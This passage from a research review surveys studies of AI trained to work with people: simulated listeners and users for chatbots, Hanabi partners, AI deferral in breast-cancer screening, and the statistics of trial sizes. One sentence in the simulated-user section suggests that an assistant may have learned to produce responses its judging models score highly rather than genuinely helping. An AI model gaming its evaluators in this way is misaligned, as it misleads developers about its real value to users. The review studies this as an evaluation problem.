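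Language models, the programs behind chatbots, show confidence through their wording as well as numbers. *LACIE* (2024) describes a way to train this wording with a simulated listener, a second language model that reads each answer and decides whether to accept it. Training favours right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects. Li and Steyvers use the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well an AI's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *LACIE* targets the same kind of separation, but measures it by the listener's acceptance instead of the AI's stated confidence.

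With the simulated listener, the models scored an average of 13.3 points higher on this measure (AUC) than standard models trained only to give true answers. However, the listener accepted fewer of the right answers, and the models declined to answer more often.

In the human test, people accepted or rejected a model's answers. They accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the listener-trained model than from its base model, and rejected only one more right answer. The benefit seen with simulated listeners therefore carried over to people, while the increase in rejected right answers almost disappeared. The base model is a weak baseline, because training for truth alone also usually raised the simulated AUC.

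This is the only study in the section that counts correct decisions about individual answers. But a person who rejects a wrong answer still doesn't have the right one. In Bansal and colleagues' accept-or-solve model, the person would then have to solve the problem, and team accuracy would depend on how well they did.

### Conversations with a simulated user

Developers often train chatbots by rewarding one reply at a time, which favours answers that look complete over questions about what the user wants. *CollabLLM* (2025) presents a method that rewards each reply based on the conversation that follows it. A language model playing the user continues the conversation several times from each possible reply, and the reward is the average score of these continuations. The score depends on the quality of the result, how engaging the conversation is and how long it gets.

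In simulated conversations, the trained model's task performance was 18.5% higher than the comparison models'. In a live study with 201 people, user satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time. Task performance and satisfaction are different measures, so the similar percentages don't show that the gain stayed the same with people.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the simulated user matters by training several copies of one small language model and changing only the simulated user. The simplest simulated user was a language model instructed to play a human user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Two other language models, given the user's goal, scored each conversation, and their average score was the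 reward.

The live study's format came from CollabLLM. On Prolific, 283 people worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement for at least five turns. At each turn, they saw two assistants' replies side by side and chose the better one.

| Test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with user based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' score with the role-playing user (0–100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
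| Judges' score with the user based on real messages (0–100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Win rate against the untrained assistant, stored conversations | – | 55.4% | 68.4% |
| Win rate against the untrained assistant, live | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

(A win rate of 50% means no difference.)

Real people found the assistant trained with the role-playing user no better than the untrained one (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user, both to the untrained one and to the other trained one (57.3%). Its lead was smaller than on stored conversations, although those covered many tasks besides writing. A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would have seen a gain of 20 points and concluded that the two trained assistants were equally good.

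Testing with a different simulated user would have predicted the correct ranking but overstated the role-play-trained assistant's gain. With the simulated user based on real messages, that assistant still appeared to gain 12 points, while people noticed no gain. Part of the reason may be that the same two language models scored the conversations in training and in these simulated tests, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses that these models score highly. Its advantage was small on the stored conversations, which had different judges.

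Suh and colleagues blame the role-playing user for being too clear and cooperative. Real users leave things out, change direction and get frustrated. Using a larger language model to play the user didn't help significantly. Assistants did better on stored conversations when the role-playing user they trained with started with a real person's first message (a win rate of 59.9%) or had a random personality trait, such as impatience (61.3%). Neither of these assistants was tested in the live study, so its result of 50.6% applies only to the simplest kind of role play.

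The live format may also hide some of the difference between assistants. After each turn, the conversation continued from the reply the person had chosen, so one assistant could be helped or hindered by the other's earlier replies. Someone who used a single assistant throughout would experience all the consequences of its earlier replies.

CollabLLM also relied on a role-playing user, yet people benefited. Its reward depended on the conversation's length as well as its quality. Perhaps learning to ask early what someone wants is useful even if the simulated user is unrealistic. This is a guess, because no study has compared the two rewards with the same simulated user.

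### What changed with real people

| Outcome with people | Study | Compared with the simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | *LACIE* | Benefit held, and the cost in rejected right answers almost disappeared |
| Shared game score | Carroll and colleagues | Same ranking overall, smaller gain |
| Shared game score | Yu and colleagues | Belief agent first, as with simulated people who guess its goal |
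| Blocks placed and removed | Laidlaw and colleagues | Still fewer than when building alone |
| Time spent | *CollabLLM* | 10.4% less, with no matching simulated figure |
| Helpfulness or satisfaction | Laidlaw and colleagues; *CollabLLM* | Trained assistant ahead in both |
| Choice between two replies | Suh and colleagues | Gain from the role-playing user gone, gain from the realistic user still present |

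The gain carried over to tests with people in every case where researchers had built the simulated partner from recordings of people. Where a language model played the person instead, the results are mixed. The simulated listener may have worked because it only had to say yes or no, which leaves fewer ways to differ from a real person than a whole conversation does.

Several of these outcomes are participants' opinions, which can differ from how well they performed. A person can be satisfied with an essay that hasn't improved, or dislike a partner who helps her score well.

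### Whether people prefer the partners they score best with

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 241 people played the card game Hanabi with AI partners. Hanabi players see their partner's cards but not their own. They take turns giving a limited hint, discarding a card or playing one, and try to stack the cards of each colour in order, for a team score of up to 25 points. The study used eight AI players, one of which chose its moves at random. Each person played four games with one AI and four with another. The first game with each AI didn't count. Participants rated the teamwork with each AI from 0 to 35.

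People rated teamwork only slightly higher when they scored more, even though they earned a dollar for every point of their average score. The correlation between scores and ratings was 0.35, so scores account for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Without the random player, the correlation was 0.20, which accounts for about 4%. A game score 10 points higher went with a rating 2 to 4 points higher.

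The correlation probably understates how much people value a partner who helps them score. Each score is an average of three games, so it depends on the luck of the cards. It also depends on the person's own skill, so a beginner may score badly with a partner she likes.

Scores with unfamiliar AI partners were an even worse guide to people's ratings. Without the random player, the correlation between the two was 0.05, which is not significant. An AI trained with Other-Play averaged 16.4 points with these partners, the highest of the eight, but people rated its teamwork about the same as that of SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules and averaged 10.4.

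Some of the highest ratings went to AIs trained by *off-belief learning*, which at its simplest level teaches an AI to rely on what the game reveals instead of on private signals between copies of itself. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* reports that the method uses no human data but improved play with a program that imitates people, and that many Hanabi players found the resulting AIs more intuitive. The offline test with the imitation program agreed with the live ratings, while the tests with unfamiliar AI partners did not.

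Siu and colleagues also report that an AI's average score with copies of itself predicted ratings better than the score people achieved with it, but this holds only if the random player is included (0.45 against 0.35). Without the random player, the score people achieved was the better predictor (0.20 against 0.17).

Obvious mistakes seem to annoy people. Participants could press a button when a move looked questionable, and in 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the AI had played a card, the AI already had enough information to know that the card couldn't be played. The researchers suggest that such moves help explain the low ratings of the Other-Play AI. But in games between AIs, the Other-Play AI made these moves only slightly more often than one of the highly rated off-belief players (a frequency of 0.012 against 0.010), so they can't be the whole explanation.

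A simulated partner built from recordings of people playing with each other won't learn how people react to a strange AI. Siu and colleagues note that such recordings probably miss the loss of trust during a game and the change in effort or strategy that may follow. An agent trained with such a partner is not penalized for a move that looks foolish but scores well. In these experiments, people had to finish the game with the partner they were given, whereas a user who dislikes an assistant at work can often turn it off.

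## Deferral in breast screening and other clinical use

In two studies of more than 100,000 women each, radiologists in Germany and Sweden worked with AI that sorts breast-screening scans. The developers trained these AIs to recognise cancer, without a team loss, so the studies test deferral in practice but can't show whether training for team performance helps. A system called CoDoC learns from clinicians' decisions, but its developers tested it only on stored data.

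In most European programmes, two radiologists read each scan (*double reading*) and call a woman back for tests if they suspect cancer. Screening finds cancer in about 6 women per 1,000, so a reader who cleared every scan would be right more than 99% of the time. Researchers therefore report *sensitivity* (the share of cancers that readers catch) and specificity separately, or count the cancers found and the women called back.

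### CoDoC: when to believe the AI

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, which is designed for hospitals that use an AI they cannot retrain. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score z between 0 and 1, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. From these it learns at which scores clinicians do better than the AI.

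Suppose the AI reports cancer when z is at least θ, and the hospital gives sensitivity a weight of λ and specificity a weight of 1 − λ. Below θ, the AI would clear the woman. Deferring helps if she has cancer and clinicians call her back, and hurts if she is healthy and they call her back. CoDoC therefore defers when

λ · f(z, called back | cancer) > (1 − λ) · f(z, called back | healthy)

where f(z, called back | cancer) measures how common it is, among women with cancer, to have a score of z and a call-back from clinicians. Above θ, the AI would call the woman back, so deferring matters only if clinicians would clear her. CoDoC then defers when

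(1 − λ) · f(z, cleared | healthy) > λ · f(z, cleared | cancer)

Typically, the AI decides cases with very low or very high scores, and clinicians decide those in between. Because cancers are rare, CoDoC smooths the frequencies, which helped when there were few past cases to learn from. On large datasets, simply trying out thresholds, as Bondi and colleagues did for wildlife photographs, gave nearly identical results.

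The main test used scans of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The version tuned for specificity reduced call-backs from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%. The version tuned for sensitivity would catch about 14 more cancers than double reading but raise about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues still class its specificity as "non-inferior", because their test allowed specificity to be up to 5 points lower.

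They also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, with five commercial AIs that screen for tuberculosis. CoDoC improved on three of the AIs. For the two most accurate AIs, even a rule tuned on the test answers could hardly have done better than the AI alone. Deferral based on an AI's confidence can't help if radiologists are no more accurate than the AI at any confidence score.

None of these tests is a live study. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the research "purely theoretical" in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*. The radiologists read the scans in the ordinary mix, years before CoDoC existed, but radiologists using CoDoC would receive only the scans it deferred. CoDoC defers about a third of the scans (0.7 ÷ 2.1). By the break-even rule, its 0.8-point gain in specificity over double reading would disappear if radiologists' specificity on the deferred scans fell by about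 2.4 points.

The AI's scores can change too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, where its output did not affect patients' care. The new scans differed enough from the stored ones that the AI needed new thresholds.

### PRAIM: a normal tag and a safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. The AI tagged the least suspicious 57% of scans as "normal" and provided a *safety net* for the most suspicious 1.5%. In the safety net, the radiologist first read the scan without help, and if she judged it unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider.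 The other scans received no AI label. Radiologists still read every scan, so the AI decided no cases alone.

The analysis covers 461,818 women. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI software, and in the control group if neither did. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, which is not a significant difference.

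In the AI group, radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 safety-net alerts, and 204 of the women involved had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. The true number may be slightly lower, since the other radiologist might have flagged some of the scans independently.

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software, and their worklist showed which scans the AI had tagged as normal before they chose. Some read the tagged scans with the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the usual program had better tools for examining suspicious images. The control group therefore had more of the difficult scans and more cancers. Some of its readers also knew, by elimination, that the AI had not tagged their scans as normal.

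Without adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, and the call-back rates were 44.5 and 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the scan. Correcting for the AI group's easier scans should have made its call-back rate look even worse, so the improvement probably comes from adjusting for the radiologists. Those who call back more women seem to have used the AI more often. The researchers ran several checks, including one with a fake intervention that correctly showed almost no effect, but the result still depends on the statistical model much more than a randomised trial's would.

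### MASAI: one reader or two

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The AI scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read the 7% that scored 10. The score therefore determined whether a scan got a second reader, and a human always made the final decision.

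The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they didn't choose when to use the AI. For scans in the AI group, they could see the risk scores from the start. At the end of their reading, they turned on marks showing suspicious regions for scans scoring 8 or more.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. An *interval cancer* is one that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

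| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. The result narrowly met that limit, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

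The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared later. If the groups began with similar numbers of cancers, most of the extra ones found would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, though some might never have caused harm. These extra cancers also raise the measured sensitivity, because they add to the number found without reducing the number missed. The fall in interval cancers alone would raise sensitivity by about 3 percentage points instead of 6.7.

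The 44% reduction in readings is much more certain. It would reduce the need for radiologists by less than 44%, because screening is only part of their job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that halving the readings in Norway would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload.

MASAI changed the number of readers and introduced AI advice at the same time, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Advice probably explains much of the improvement in detection, since removing a second reader should not by itself help find cancers. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, an AI replaced one of the two radiologists. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, detection was only 4% higher than with two radiologists, compared with 29% in MASAI. The trials used different AIs, which could also explain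 the difference.

MASAI's radiologists may have improved with practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it for the first 80,033 women. The final totals imply rates of about 7 and 4.5 for the remaining 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the AI and trusted it more as follow-up tests confirmed its findings. But the later rates are based on only about 150 cancers, so a change of this size could easily be due to chance.

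### When no radiologist reads the low-risk scans

A Spanish trial came closer to full deferral. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues had the AI automatically label low-risk scans as normal, while two radiologists read the others with AI support. The paired trial compared the two ways of working on the same women.

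According to the abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Call-backs also rose by 14.8% (95% interval 9.0% to 20.6%), which was above the trial's limit.

Eisemann and colleagues had calculated what would happen in Germany if the AI alone cleared every scan it tagged as normal and the radiologists' actual decisions were kept for the rest. They predicted 16.7% more cancers found and 15.0% fewer call-backs than with standard double reading. The Spanish trial found a similar increase in cancers, but call-backs rose by about 15%. The trial isn't a direct test of the German forecast, because the countries, the AIs and the form of AI support all differed. One possible reason for the different call-back results is that radiologists flag more scans when they know the AI has removed the easy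 ones, which a calculation from stored decisions would miss.

### Whether radiologists read differently

In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those without a tag and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. Scans tagged as normal are also easier to read, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so the tag may not be why radiologists read them faster.

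The counts of what radiologists did with these scans are more informative, because the AI also assessed the control group's scans without showing its results.

| Scans the AI rated normal | Tag available to at least one reader | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent for joint discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women called back per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

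Radiologists who saw the tag were no less willing to flag a scan, but they found fewer cancers, 0.13 per 1,000 compared with 0.23 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 16 more, far fewer than the 204 found after safety-net alerts. The difference in rates is borderline statistically significant, and radiologists may have switched to their usual software when a tagged scan looked suspicious.

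MASAI's researchers wanted the AI's risk scores to influence radiologists. They expected this "beneficial bias" to reduce false alarms on low-risk scans and missed cancers on high-risk ones. But the radiologists didn't always defer to the AI. They were told to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they called back only 38.9% of them.

Smaller experiments show more clearly that AI can change how professionals read scans. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten experienced readers from Britain's screening programme. When the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers also looked at these scans less thoroughly. However, the researchers selected scans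 on which the AI was wrong, whereas in ordinary screening few of the scans that an AI rates as low-risk contain a cancer.

The mix of scans seems to affect how radiologists read them, even without AI advice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set containing far more cancers than usual. Without AI, their sensitivity was much higher and their specificity much lower than in the original screening assessments. They knew that their decisions would not affect patients, which could explain part of the difference. In the galaxy experiment, by contrast, people became less accurate on the class they saw most often.

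If radiologists respond to deferral in the same way, stored readings will underestimate both the number of cancers they catch in the deferred set and their false alarms. In PRAIM's AI group, about 16 per 1,000 scans not tagged as normal had cancer, compared with 6 per 1,000 overall. This shift is much smaller than in these experiments, so the effect in practice may be small.

### Models trained to defer

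A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no prospective trial of a model trained with a deferral objective. The search did not cover medical databases or trial registries, so such a trial may exist.

Researchers are still developing these methods on stored medical data. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that assesses liver scarring and uses the AI's confidence to decide when a radiologist is needed. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the AI was better at recognising early scarring. On test scans, the system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

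*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes a system that can defer a case to a doctor and show the doctor the AI's guidance, in addition to the usual options of letting the AI decide or deferring without advice. The researchers suggest using the system outside normal hours, when the doctor on duty may not be a specialist in the right field.

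## Tasks, sample sizes and what the studies could detect

The live studies range in size from 16 people, who built houses with Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant, to 2,751, who chose from Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez's lists. The table gives the designs of the main studies, including the galaxy experiment in *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026). In the last column, "trained" means researchers trained an AI, or a rule for deferring or advising, with people's behaviour in mind. "Tuned" means they adjusted a few settings around a finished AI, and "by hand" means they chose the AI's errors or the mix of cases themselves.

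| Study | Task | Participants | People | Decisions per person | Compared with | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues | Naming objects and dogs | Crowdworkers | 130 | 18 | Standard adviser | Trained |
| Inkpen and colleagues | Finding stalled blood vessels | Players of a science game | 58 | 140 (80 with AI) | Players alone, other error balances | By hand |
| Xu and colleagues | Boxing faces in videos | Professional annotators | 78 | 24 videos, then 12 without AI | No AI, more cautious AI | By hand |
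| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Two-choice questions | Lay people | 300 | 32 | Honest confidence | Tuned |
| Li and Steyvers | Judging dot colours | Lay people | 110 | 100 | Other simulated AIs | By hand |
| Hemmer and colleagues | Naming distorted photographs | Crowdworkers | 196 | 20 | People alone | Trained |
| Bondi and colleagues | Spotting wild animals | Crowdworkers | 198 | 80 | Same images, other messages | Tuned |
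| Pesenti and colleagues | Sorting galaxies | Crowdworkers | 226 | 150 | Balanced mix | By hand |
| Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez | Choosing labels from a list | Crowdworkers | 2,751 | about 71 | Other lists, free choice | Tuned |
| Straitouri and colleagues | Wildfire game | Crowdworkers | 1,600 | 10 games | Free choice, AI alone | Tuned |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Matching patients to appointments | Lay people | 800 | 8 tasks | Other divisions of the work | Tuned |
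| Agarwal and colleagues | Fact-checking | Crowdworkers | 2,000 | 40 | Other rules | Tuned |
| Noti and Chen | Predicting defendants' violations | Crowdworkers | 1,096 | 50 | No, random or constant advice | Trained |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Animal pictures, exam questions | Lay people | 30 and 50 | 100 and 60 | Fixed kinds of support | Trained during use |
| Carroll and colleagues | Cooking game | Crowdworkers | 60 | 5 games | Agents trained without human data | Trained |
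| Yu and colleagues | Grid game | Crowdworkers | 200 | 30 rounds | Self-play and behaviour agents | Trained |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Building a house | Game players | 16 | 5 houses | Building alone, other helpers | Trained |
| Suh and colleagues | Writing with a chatbot | Crowdworkers | 283 | 1 text, 5 or more turns | Untrained assistant | Trained |
| MASAI trial | Breast screening | Radiologists | 16 | about 10,700 readings | Double reading | Standard |

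Studies of tuned systems had the largest samples, because researchers needed many people to try out the possible settings. The studies that most directly compared a team-trained model with one trained without regard to people had only 60 to 200 participants in their main tests.

### The design effect

The 130 people in the WoofNette trial made 18 decisions each, or 2,340 in total, but these aren't 2,340 independent pieces of evidence. A worker who knows dog breeds will get most of the dogs right, and one who isn't paying attention will get many wrong, so a researcher who has seen 17 of a person's decisions can partly predict the 18th.

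The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this overlap. It is the share of the total variation in decisions that comes from differences between people. If everyone is equally accurate, ρ is 0. If some people are always right and the others always wrong, ρ is 1, and 18 decisions by one person are worth no more than one. When each person makes m decisions, the *design effect* is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

A study needs this many times the decisions it would need if they were all independent. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for students taught in groups, where ρ is mostly between 0 and 0.20. The same formula applies to repeated measurements on one person. In an example from *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians*, surgeons place about ten electrodes in each patient, and a ρ of 0.2 raises the number of electrodes needed per group from 32 to 90.

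If ρ = 0.05 for image labelling and average accuracy is 70%, people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 points. With 18 decisions each, the design effect is 1 + 17 × 0.05 = 1.85, so one person's 18 decisions are worth about 10 independent ones, and all 2,340 are worth about 1,265. One person's decisions are never worth more than 1/ρ = 20 independent ones, however many images she labels.

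### How many people a trial needs

*Power* is the chance that a trial finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Suppose that one group uses a standard adviser and is right with probability p₁, and another uses a team-trained adviser and is right with probability p₂. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

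independent decisions. (The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the bell curve.) Multiplying by the design effect and dividing by m gives the number of people.

Detecting a rise from 68% to 75% requires 649 independent decisions per group. The design effect raises this to 1,200, or about 67 people making 18 decisions each. Detecting a rise from 70% to 72% requires 8,077 independent decisions per group, which the design effect raises to about 14,940, or about 830 people.

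A trial of 130 people is therefore about the right size to detect a gain of 7 points. It would have only a 12% chance of detecting a gain of 2 points and a 7% chance of detecting a gain of 1 point. Simulations often predict gains this small. In Amin and colleagues' simulation, for example, the single team-trained advisers gained 0.8 and 1.8 points. Finding no significant gain in a trial of 130 people would be almost no evidence against such a prediction.

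The value of ρ is an assumption, because Mahmood and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between people. For the 7-point gain, the number needed per group would be about 36 if ρ were 0 and 159 if it were 0.20.

Asking each person for more decisions helps, but only up to a point:

| True accuracies | People per group, 18 decisions each | 150 decisions each | Unlimited decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
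| 68% and 75% | 67 | 37 | 33 |
| 70% and 72% | 830 | 455 | 404 |
| 70% and 71% | 3,360 | 1,840 | 1,630 |

Researchers can recruit far fewer people if each person uses both advisers, since differences in skill then cancel out. With 75 decisions per adviser, about 100 people in total, instead of 910, could be enough to detect a 2-point gain, provided that everyone benefits about equally. Bondi and colleagues used a design of this kind, as did MASAI, where radiologists read scans for both groups. The drawback is that people carry their experience from one adviser to the other. Someone who has lost trust in the first may also ignore the second, and a trial of team training needs to measure that kind of response.

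The images are a sample too. Suppose the gain from a team-trained adviser varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 300 images, the average gain has a standard error of at least 1.2 points (20 ÷ √300). Detecting a 2-point gain on images of this kind would require nearly 800 images, even with unlimited participants.

Before recruiting, Pesenti and colleagues simulated their analysis with differences between people and between images, and estimated that 210 people would give 84% power to detect a small effect. A more common method is to enter a default effect size into a standard formula. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) assumed a "moderate" effect with four groups and arrived at 230 people. With two groups, a moderate effect is half a standard deviation of people's scores, or about 7 points in the 18-decision example. Researchers who use a default that sounds modest may therefore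 be assuming a gain as large as the one in the WoofNette trial.

### Why small trials exaggerate

With 65 people per group, the measured gain has a standard error of about 2.55 points, so only measured gains of about 5 points or more count as significant. If the true gain is 2 points, every significant trial in the right direction overstates it by at least 3 points. The average significant result would be about 6 points, three times the true gain. Statisticians call this overestimation the *winner's curse*.

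Significant results exaggerate the true effect more when a study has less power. In simulations described in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, significant results were about 1.4 times the true effect at 46% power and 1.8 times at 22%. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the median power in a large collection of randomised trials at 13%, where a significant result is on average 2.9 times the true effect. At 80% power, the exaggeration is only about an eighth.

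The WoofNette gain of 6.6 points could therefore be a fair estimate of a large gain or a lucky result from a small one. Under the assumptions above, this result is about five times as likely if the true gain is 7 points as if it is 2. That favours the large gain, but someone who initially thought small gains were five times as common as large ones should now be undecided. A second trial of the same size would help if researchers committed in advance to reporting the result, whatever it was.

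### Preregistration and the choice of baseline

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers publish their hypotheses, main outcome, rules for excluding participants and planned analysis before collecting data. It also recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, so that others can plan the next trial without guessing its value. Exclusion rules matter because online studies can lose many participants. Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 people and excluded 74 for leaving the browser tab more than once. When they repeated the analysis with everyone included, the results were almost the same.

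For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines set a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of 0.05. This would raise the number of people needed per group from 67 to about 113 to detect the 7-point gain, and from 830 to about 1,410 to detect the 2-point gain. The WoofNette result would then be only suggestive, since its p-value is about 0.01 when each person counts once. Testing whether a gain differs between two kinds of user, such as novices and experts, requires about four times as many people as testing the gain.

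The guidelines also ask researchers to justify their control condition. Comparing people with and without an AI can't show whether training the model for teamwork helped, because a standard model might have helped just as much. The control group needs a standard model with the same interface. Researchers also need the scores of people alone and of each model alone to tell whether the team did better than either.

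Researchers can also use as a baseline the best decision that anyone could have made with the information on the screen. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers need this baseline before they can blame poor results on biased participants. In their example, someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast may have made the right decision even if it doesn't rain. Of 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision. Li and Steyvers' formula for an ideal user is a baseline of this type.

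### The wider record of human-AI teams

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of experiments that report all three scores. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different measures on one scale, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

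| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team vs people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team vs the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but the average team did worse than its better member would have done alone. In the 18-decision example, a g of −0.23 would mean a loss of about 3 points. The baseline, the better member's score, may be slightly too high because choosing the higher of two measured scores also selects for luck.

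In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (+0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to +0.87. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference overall. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded the type of AI but not whether its developers had trained it for team performance, so the review describes the problem that team training is meant to solve but doesn't test whether such training works.

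The comparison with the better member showed no sign of publication bias. In the comparison with people alone, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, as they would if journals or researchers favoured positive results.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to do the searching and data extraction. They found the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Teams did better when people and AI divided the work, although this is a correlation across very different experiments.

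### What crowdworkers labelling images can show

Nine of the 19 designs in the table involve labelling or checking images. These tasks suit researchers because the answers are known, each decision takes seconds and almost anyone can take part. But participants usually have no information that the AI lacks, and their mistakes have no consequences. A loan officer who has met the borrower may know things the AI doesn't, and her mistakes can hurt the borrower or the lender.

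Only Xu and colleagues' annotators and MASAI's radiologists were doing their own jobs. It isn't clear how much this matters, because the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, while the 2026 one found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants. If the 2026 finding holds for team-trained models, crowdworker trials may understate how much the models help professionals. But professionals make different errors, so a model trained to compensate for crowdworkers' weaknesses might not help professionals at all. Developers would then have to measure professionals' performance and retrain the model.

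The stakes were low. A WoofNette participant could earn at most 90 cents in bonuses, and Pesenti and colleagues offered £5 to the 15 best performers. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) notes that studies with crowdworkers mostly rely on payment to motivate them. But larger bonuses made no difference to the people who solved Sühr and colleagues' problems without a model. Paying more may therefore not be enough to reproduce the stakes of a job where a mistake can harm a patient or end a career.

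Most studies also lasted a single session, and many gave no feedback. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 papers on people working with AI agents, found little research on how teams form or how they improve over the long term. With more time and feedback, people might learn to use a team-trained adviser better, or they might lose trust in it.

Another limit is that about a third of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) used simulated AIs. Researchers can change one property of a simulated AI at a time, but an AI whose errors follow a regular pattern may be easier to work with than a real one.

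### Models far more accurate than their users

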